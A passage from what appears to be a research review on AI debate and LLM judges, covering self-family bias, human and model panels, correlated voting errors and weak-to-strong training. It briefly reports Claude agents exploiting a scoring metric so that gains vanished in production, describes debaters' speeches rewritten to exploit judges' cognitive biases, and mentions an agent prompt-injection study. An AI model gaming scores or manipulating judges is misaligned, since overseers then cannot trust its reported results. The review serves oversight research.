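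| Strict | 80% | 20% | 80% | 94% | 14 points |

The strict checker rejects many right answers, but the solver can replace them by trying again, whereas a wrong answer that the lenient checker accepts is final. The formula overestimates the improvement on problems that the solver can't do at all, because each new attempt produces another wrong answer. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the procedure on 144 solver-checker pairs. The actual improvements followed the predicted ones, more closely with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

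Having a model check its own answers gave the smallest gains. Using another model from the same family gave somewhat larger gains, and using one from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate checkers overall. But they accepted wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family more often than weaker solvers did, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

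One explanation is that checkers accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. For cross-family pairs, the gain fell clearly as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the checker assigned to the solver's text, showed the same pattern.

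Another explanation is that capable models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Suppose a model's first draft contains 40 mistakes, and the model can recognise 25 of them. If it corrects those 25 while solving, the remaining 15 are ones it can't recognise, so asking it to check again achieves little. A model with different weaknesses has a better chance of catching them than a related model with the same weaknesses, which will miss many of them too.

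Training models to reason raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average and that of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2. As expected, both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. But they became much better at checking other families, since they knew more and could apply that knowledge to mistakes they wouldn't have made.

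The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of cross-family checking, because its averages don't account for differences in solver strength. When a strong model checks solvers from other families, many of them are weaker, and their mistakes are easier to spot than its own. Weaker solvers also have more room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60.

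The definition of a family could bias the result in the opposite direction. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its large model. Some pairs counted as cross-family therefore share a base model, which would make cross-family pairs look more like same-family pairs than they should.

Gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than in tests of factual knowledge. A judge can check a finished Sudoku by going through the rows, columns and boxes, even if it couldn't solve the puzzle itself, but it usually has to know a fact to confirm it. A judge from another family will help with factual questions only where it knows something the proposer doesn't.

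### Preference for a relative's text

Judges also favour models from their own family on tasks with no single right answer, so shared mistakes can't fully explain this preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a regression to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from differences in quality, and included a term for answers by other models in the judge's family. GPT and Claude judges gave these answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such bias.

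The finding for GPT comes from only two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, judging each other. The effects were small. The paper suggests estimating a judge's bias on a labelled sample and subtracting it from later scores.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference in four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 open-ended prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

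To measure preference, Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges supported the same family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would also pick up differences in answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi looked impartial, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so a fair Qwen judge would also choose Qwen often. The table gives the average support for each family, counting a tie as half a win.

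| Family judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |

Qwen and Yi share a bias toward their own families. The Yi judge supported its family's answers more than the other judges did, but this bias had been hard to see because Yi's answers were weak. The result held when Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts as a separate measure of quality.

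Familiar wording may account for much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. On average, judges assigned a probability of about 50% to tokens in answers from their own family, compared with about 25% for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family membership fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant.

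The 61% doesn't measure how much familiarity contributes to the bias. A clear, well-organised answer may be both better and easier to predict, and coefficients in this kind of model can shift for purely statistical reasons. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

Answer order was a bigger problem for these judges. The verdict changed in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties. This stops a judge that always picks the first answer from distorting the result, but it also hides any family preference in those comparisons.

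Newer judges also favor their own model family, though not always by enough to matter. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of the three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge still ranked its own family last. In *INFUSE* (2026), a study of agents that read malicious instructions, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards GPT agents when judging whether an attack had succeeded, but the differences between the agents were about ten times as large.

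A judge's preference for its own model family matters more when candidates are close in quality. In *ProactBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge ranked GPT-5.5 first overall, but judges from Anthropic and Moonshot both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first on the same 50 dialogues. Differences in judging standards could also produce such a disagreement, but a developer using only the GPT judge would not have seen it.

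*User as Code* (2026) provides a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked answers that a Gemini judge had already marked. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on one of the two benchmarks, and the rankings stayed the same on both. However, Gemini had written the answers for every system in the comparison, so a bias toward Gemini's text would have raised all the scores together without changing the rankings.

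A control test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) has a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-7B wrote short, true accounts of conversations and then altered them to make false ones. Judges had to pick out the true account, and scored 1 if they always ranked it above the false ones and 0.5 if they guessed. Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as the writer, had no advantage over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It scored 0.988 to DeepSeek's 0.999 when the judges could consult the transcript, and 0.605 to 0.615 when they had only a description of a model's internal activity.

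The test gives some reassurance that a judge won't do better merely because a model from its own family wrote the material. But the same Qwen model wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a preference for Qwen's style couldn't have helped the judge choose between them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found when judges compared answers from different families. The test is closer to a debate between two copies of one model, where such a preference cancels out.

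A developer can keep a judge from favoring a debater from its own model family by choosing both debaters from the same family or by choosing a judge from a different family than either debater.

### When a relative is still the better choice

A judge from the same model family has practical advantages. A lab already has its earlier models, knows how it trained them, and can run them without sending confidential material to a competitor. It may also have more reason to trust a model it has watched in use for a year.

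A judge from the debaters' model family might also follow their reasoning more easily, because similar training has given it similar habits. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Elasky and colleagues had no judges from other families for comparison. In Denamganaï's test, the Qwen judge was no better than the DeepSeek judge at telling Qwen's true accounts from its false ones. However, the DeepSeek judge was a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and greater ability could have hidden any advantage the Qwen judge had from judging its own family.

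*HALLMARK* (2026) provides further, though weak, evidence that familiarity with a text doesn't help a judge detect falsehoods in it. Three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to detect false citations from several sources. All three caught the smallest share, 66% to 73%, of those written by GPT-5.1. The evidence is weak because GPT-5.1's fabrications may have been better made than the others.

Accuracy is the strongest reason to choose a judge from the proposer's model family. Suppose such a judge would itself make half of the proposer's mistakes. If it catches 20% of those and 70% of the rest, it catches 45% of all the mistakes. An unrelated judge that catches 40% is worse, even though it is more independent. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they simulated companies that used language models to help with hiring. The companies hired the best applicants when they used the latest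 model from each developer, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did.

If two judges are about equally capable, the evidence favours the one from a different family than the proposer, provided that its mistakes differ from the proposer's. The case is strongest for models with extensive reasoning training, which gained least from checking themselves in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. It is weaker when the alternative judge is another company's leading model, because leading models from different companies may share as many errors as models from the same family.

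A developer who wants to keep a trusted model from the proposer's family as judge could instead take the critic from another family. The critic might then find a mistake that the proposer and judge would both miss, and the judge would only have to recognise that the objection is correct. Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic in each pair, so their results don't show how well this would work. The judge may also favour the proposer's wording because it is familiar, so the developer would need to check whether the judge rejects sound objections more often than it does when the proposer and critic come from the same family.

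## People, models of several families and panels as judges

A debate can have a panel of judges instead of a single person or model, and the panel's members may catch one another's mistakes. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people, models from several developers, and panels as judges of debates about the same 100 pairs of claims.

### Setting and measuring prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One statement in each pair is true, and the other fits a general misconception. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that the United States only explored the idea of supersonic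 passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that it banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, making three speeches of up to 100 words for each. The debaters had no source text and didn't know what the judge believed. Each had to defend the general belief behind its statement, because two copies of a model trained to be truthful might otherwise have come to agree.

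Judges picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did both again after reading the debate. The first answer is the direct-answering baseline, and comparing it with the second shows how many mistakes the debate corrected and how many right answers it overturned.

The 507 human judges were non-experts recruited online, and each judged one session. About half began with the true general belief and half with the misconception. The topics were unfamiliar, so these beliefs were probably weak. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who are strongly committed to an answer, a case Michael and colleagues also left open.

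The eight model judges had already learned many of the facts. To make half of them start out wrong, Carro and colleagues gave the models a true or false general belief in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). They instructed each judge to answer from that point of view, but to change its position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. With three small open models, they also tried adding a demographic persona and altering the model's internal activations. The models also judged debates without any implanted belief.

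A model that keeps an implanted belief after a debate may be unresponsive to the arguments, or it may be following its instructions. The results without implanted beliefs better reflect how a developer would use a judge.

### How much people gained

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

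The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because this group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Guessing between two statements would score 50%, and every other group started between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups also answered the same question before and after a debate, and only then discussed it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of ten points.

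Verdicts that are right 59% of the time are better than guessing but would make poor training labels. A developer could improve the labels by keeping only confident verdicts. Across the people who judged alone and those who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

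Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people asked about the claim they had just read about. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have learned nothing that carried over.

### How models from different developers judged

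The table shows the five proprietary judges' accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | Developer | No implanted belief | Implanted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 84.9% to 90.4% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86.4% to 84.9% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 85.3% to 79.0% | 52.3% to 50.8% |

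Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 had the only statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points, but the loss was not significant (p = 0.068). All three small open models lost accuracy. Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing, while the losses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were not significant.

The study's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. This contrast is about how much judges changed, not how accurate they were. All five proprietary judges were far more accurate than people after the debate because they started with more knowledge, which also left them less room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash had a net reduction in errors of about 43%, larger than GPT-5.2's, but it started with so few errors that the gain could be due to chance.

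Debate led some judges to correct false beliefs that their prompts had given them, and others to hold those beliefs more firmly. When the judge started with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 also became slightly more accurate when it started with a true belief, so debate tended to strengthen whichever belief it started with.

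Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its initial belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. It often moved towards the consultant's side, whereas a debate always gave it an argument for what it already believed.

### Whether model family explains the pattern

Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge from the debaters' family, lost accuracy, while GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy and gained. With only one related judge, it is unclear whether its family, its ability or something particular to that model caused the loss, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that a judge from another family is safer.

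Judges from the same developer also differed widely. Among Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by three points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed, and Gemma-3-4B's fell by 25 points. OpenAI's two models reversed order when they received implanted beliefs, with GPT-4o's accuracy rising and GPT-5.2's barely changing. If the developer were the main influence, these results should have been more alike.

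A preference for Claude's style probably doesn't explain the result either, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus might still find the same false arguments convincing, but the experiment can't distinguish this from Sonnet being generally weak at judging arguments.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far below it. But GPT-5.2 gained from debate, even though it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should have a smaller gap still. Human judges also gained, though their gap was probably the largest. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

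The judges differed in capability, starting accuracy and family, so it isn't possible to tell from the results which of these mattered. Testing the effect of family would require debates by models from at least two developers, and judges from both developers that are equally accurate without help. If each judge then did worse on debates by its own developer's model, family would be the likely cause.

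### How presentation and trust mislead people

The debaters that persuaded people in these experiments had not been trained to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. A model trained to win debates could learn to do so.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation alone can change people's verdicts. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who hadn't read the story. The experimenters then rewrote only one side's speeches in ways meant to trigger common errors of judgment, for instance by making them longer or more technical. They rewrote the right side's speeches as often as the wrong side's.

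Each of 369 people judged one debate. The analysis modelled the probability of choosing side A as

$$P(A) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X)$$

where *X* is 1 if the experimenters had rewritten side A, −1 if they had rewritten side B, and 0 if they had rewritten neither. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The average shift towards the rewritten side is then

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)]$$

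The shift was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If people would otherwise have split evenly, the rewritten side would win about 59% of the time. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a significant effect on its own, though their estimated effects were similar, at 7 to 11 points.

These debates don't show how often ordinary rhetoric misleads people, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. But training selects arguments in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever has worked on the judge. The shift is worryingly close in size to the ten points that people gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, although the tasks were different, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

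Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, but not if the tricks helped a false claim more than a true one. The experiment doesn't rule that out.

People can also be too ready to believe a model because it is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. People saw GPT-4's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

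The group without suggestions averaged 74% accuracy, and the group with them averaged 73%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so believing it every time would have worked as well as 20 minutes of research. People raised their confidence even when the model was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

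The main experiment had no debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and half of them also read a single argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, in which an opponent could supply the contradicting evidence that people failed to find. Their results are still a good reason not to tell a human judge which answer the model would normally give.

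Judges also make mistakes through inattention. Among the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined from their hidden-story experiments, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the debate cases and 11% of the consultancy cases. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, some human judges ended debates too early. The researchers suggested making judges wait for another round after the first one or after a large change of opinion, and paying them more for being right.

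### Why a panel might help

Adding more judges can help deal with a single judge's weaknesses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge's random errors should average out during training, so the concern is systematic errors, such as those caused by a human bias. It suggests finding the right number and type of judges as one possible remedy.

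Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and a diverse jury might reduce this risk. But if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error, and adding jurors doesn't help.

Suppose a misleading argument has a 30% chance of fooling each of seven judges. If their errors are independent, the argument fools a majority only 13% of the time. If all seven have the same weakness and err together, the argument fools a majority 30% of the time. A debater in training can also try many arguments and keep the ones that fool most of the panel, so the panel needs to withstand the worst argument the debater can find as well as have a low average error rate. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to test judges against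 such worst-case arguments, which the experiments by Carro and colleagues didn't do.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists open questions about human panels, including whether to combine several people's verdicts, whether to give confident people more weight, and whether people should discuss a case before they decide. Carro and colleagues offer some first answers.

### Voting and discussion among people

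Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of people who had judged debates and worked out what each group would have decided by vote. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident people more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These were the highest accuracies for people in the study, but little of the gain came from voting. The individuals who supplied the verdicts were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about one percentage point and a weighted vote about four. With only 72 groups, either difference could be due to chance. Even if their judgments were independent, three people who are each right 61% of the time would be right only 66% of the time by majority vote.

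Discussion after the debate made no clear difference to accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When one person talked with two models that each defended one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could also be due to chance. Since a discussion takes extra time and a vote takes almost none to count, voting is the better choice for people who have already judged the debate separately.

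### Voting and discussion among models

For the model panels, Carro and colleagues implanted a true belief in some judges and a false one in the others. The majority was two to one in panels of three and four to three in panels of seven. Every debate went to one panel where most judges held the true belief and another where most held the false one.

A majority vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 55.3%. With seven copies, a simple vote scored 56.3% after the debate. A weighted vote scored 62.1%, down from 63.1% before the debate. None of the changes was significant.

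The design almost guarantees that simple voting scores near 50%, because half of the panels begin with a wrong majority and most judges keep the belief their prompt gave them. The result shows that voting can't correct a panel whose majority shares a false belief, but it doesn't measure how well voting would work among judges without implanted beliefs.

Requiring a panel of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels where most judges were right at the start, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

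Discussion without forced consensus helped only mixed panels, whose members were drawn at random from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the average accuracy of individual judges in panels of seven.

| Panel of seven | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mixed models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

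Discussion raised accuracy in mixed panels by six points, a significant gain. Three of those points only made up for accuracy the judges had lost while reading the debate, so the mixed panels finished three points above their first answers. Panels of three showed a smaller benefit from diversity, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also counted how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion.

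| Panel | Right judges who gave up their answer | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were right gave in more often than judges who were wrong, even though the right ones were more confident. In mixed panels, judges who were wrong gave in more often, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was significant only for panels of seven. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, right answers should have had an advantage in both kinds.

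The benefit may not come from mixing model families. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, while the copies did not. Some models in the mixed panels, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more willing than Claude Sonnet 4 to abandon a false belief when they judged alone, so seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have improved as well. The mixed panels also began ten points more accurate, even though the experimenters had implanted true and false beliefs in the same proportions, so some of their members evidently held the false beliefs less firmly.

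Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting with mixed panels, so a developer can't tell from this study whether a mixed panel needs to discuss a case or could simply vote.

### How many independent votes a panel has

The classical argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Independence is the doubtful assumption for model judges.

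Suppose each of *n* judges is wrong with probability ε, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The share of wrong votes varies from question to question. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give the variance of a panel's errors as

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\,r]$$

If the judges were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance of *m* votes would be ε(1 − ε)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would vary as much as the panel's votes do:

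$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Seven votes with an error correlation of 0.95 therefore count as 7/6.7, or about 1.04, independent votes. Adding judges can never raise the equivalent number of independent votes, *m*, above 1/*r*, where *r* is the error correlation.

| Error correlation | Three judges | Seven judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
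| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation by having the same model judge the same pairs of answers several times, with some randomness in its output. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to trick judges, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

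More votes therefore made little difference. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On LLMBar, predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 points if they assumed independent votes, but by 0.8 points if they allowed for the correlation.

Yang and colleagues also built juries from different model families. These juries were still less accurate than independent judges would have been, so mixing families didn't make the judges independent, though it may have reduced their correlation. The figure of 0.95 comes from one model voting repeatedly, so it isn't a good estimate for a mixed panel. For leading models from different companies, the average correlation of 0.42 found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* is more realistic. At that correlation, seven judges are worth about two independent ones.

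The audit by Yang and colleagues also included discussions between pairs of judges. When the smallest Qwen3 model discussed cases with a much stronger model, measured accuracy rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final verdict. Whenever the software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded the first answer as the judge's choice, and it didn't log how often this happened. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading later verdicts correctly, which would weaken the case for discussion in panels of unequal ability.

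### The best panel and the best single judge

A panel can be less accurate than its best member, even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the strongest when it is right. A panel helps most when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

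Laddha and colleagues compared panels with single judges using 16 small models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models marked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as right or wrong. Phi-4, the best single judge, agreed with the official marking 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury reached 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4, and the worst reached 88.82%. The difference between the best jury and Phi-4 is smaller than the sampling error, even with almost 65,000 verdicts behind each figure.

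The five best judges came from only two families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so every jury had at least two members from the same family. A more varied set of equally good judges might have gained more from voting. The judges also saw a reference answer, so their task was more like comparing two answers than deciding which debater was right. They probably failed on the same solutions because those were hard to compare with the reference. The result shows how little voting adds when good judges share most of their mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much a jury would add in debate.

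Letting the small judges discuss their verdicts did worse than voting. In the best case, three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after criticising one another's verdicts, against 87.81% for one copy alone. The best group of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a confident wrong verdict could spread from one judge to the others. These results agree with Carro and colleagues' finding that forced consensus did harm, but not with the gain they found in mixed panels of seven.

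*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best individual judge beat the panel, because voting diluted its verdicts with those of weaker judges that repeated one another. Under the formula above, nine judges are worth two independent ones if their errors have a correlation of about 0.44. An earlier study found that panels of small, varied models did better than one large judge on six datasets. Both results are possible because a panel's advantage depends on how good the best available judge is and how far the others share its errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also warns that agreement among judges does not show that a question is easy, because they may all be making the same mistake.

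A developer could save money by asking a second judge only when the first is unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a cheap model that returns only probabilities, backed up by one of three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing uncertain cases to a backup therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the ideal confidence threshold. Some of these shared errors may reflect different marking standards between the judges and the human raters, because the judges often agreed with one another more than with the raters.

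A panel could still be useful if it accepts an answer only when every judge does. This rule targets the acceptance of wrong answers, the error that does the most harm in training. For example, two judges might each accept 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones.

| Correlation between the two judges' verdicts | Wrong answers both accept | Right answers both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 81% |
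| 0.5 | 19.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second judge blocks about a third of the wrong answers that the first would have accepted, but it also lowers the share of right answers accepted by 4.5 percentage points. In debate training, rejecting those right answers would also reward the critic for bad objections. A developer can test whether a second judge is worth adding by giving it labelled answers that the first judge wrongly accepted and counting how many it rejects.

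## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A weak model can label examples for a strong model to learn from, instead of judging the strong model's arguments. The weak model, or teacher, marks answers as right or wrong from its own knowledge, and in the basic method it sees no arguments about them. The strong model, or student, trains on these labels and then works without the teacher. The method succeeds if the student becomes more accurate than the teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. In debate, no student improves on the judge's verdicts, so evidence about what makes a good teacher only partly applies to judges.

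### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They split each dataset in half and trained a small model on the first half with true labels. The small model then labelled the second half by giving each answer a probability of being right, and a larger model trained on those labels. They used only base models from the GPT-4 family, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude.

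The strong models almost always outperformed the weaker models that labeled their training data, but how far they closed the gap to strong models trained on true labels depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% for some small gaps |
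| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The weakest result is on predicting preferences, the task most relevant to judging, since developers train models on predicted preferences. As students grew larger relative to their teachers, they recovered a larger share of the performance gap on the language datasets but a smaller share on chess. Training a chain of models, each on the labels of the one before, therefore helped on chess, but it gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on preferences.

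### Keeping the student from copying mistakes

A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the preference task. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the training data was over.

To reduce copying, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

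$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here *f* is the student's probability that an answer is right, *f<sub>w</sub>* is the teacher's, and *f̂* is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes predictions that differ from their target. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the teacher's label and its own rounded prediction.

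If the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, the student's figure is rounded up to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Ordinary training on the teacher's label would pull the student down towards 0.3. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the target was at first the teacher's label alone and then gave increasing weight to the student's own answer.

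With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this objective raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was only a little larger than the teacher. The rounding rule also depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers, which a developer may not know.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much larger improvement in April 2026. Two people spent seven days on the most promising existing methods, using a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents raised this to 97% in five more days. But Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not foreseen, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished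 in production. A method that agents have tuned against one score needs testing on other models and data before anyone relies on it.

### What the student knew and what the teacher added

Burns and colleagues explain the student's success as elicitation. A large model already knows a great deal from its original training, and it learns from the weak labels only which of that knowledge the task requires. In one test, they used true labels to train a simple linear classifier on the student's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate with activations from the original model and 78% accurate with activations from a model that had first been trained on weak labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though some of those labels were wrong.

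Drawing out a strong model's knowledge with a weaker model's labels doesn't require human answers in the strong model's original training data. Burns and colleagues tested this because that data may have included similar questions with good human answers, which could have made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. They used image recognition, with a student that had seen no labels in its original training. The teacher was 56.6% accurate, and the student reached 64.2% with the teacher's labels and 74.9% with true labels. Training on the teacher's labels therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels.

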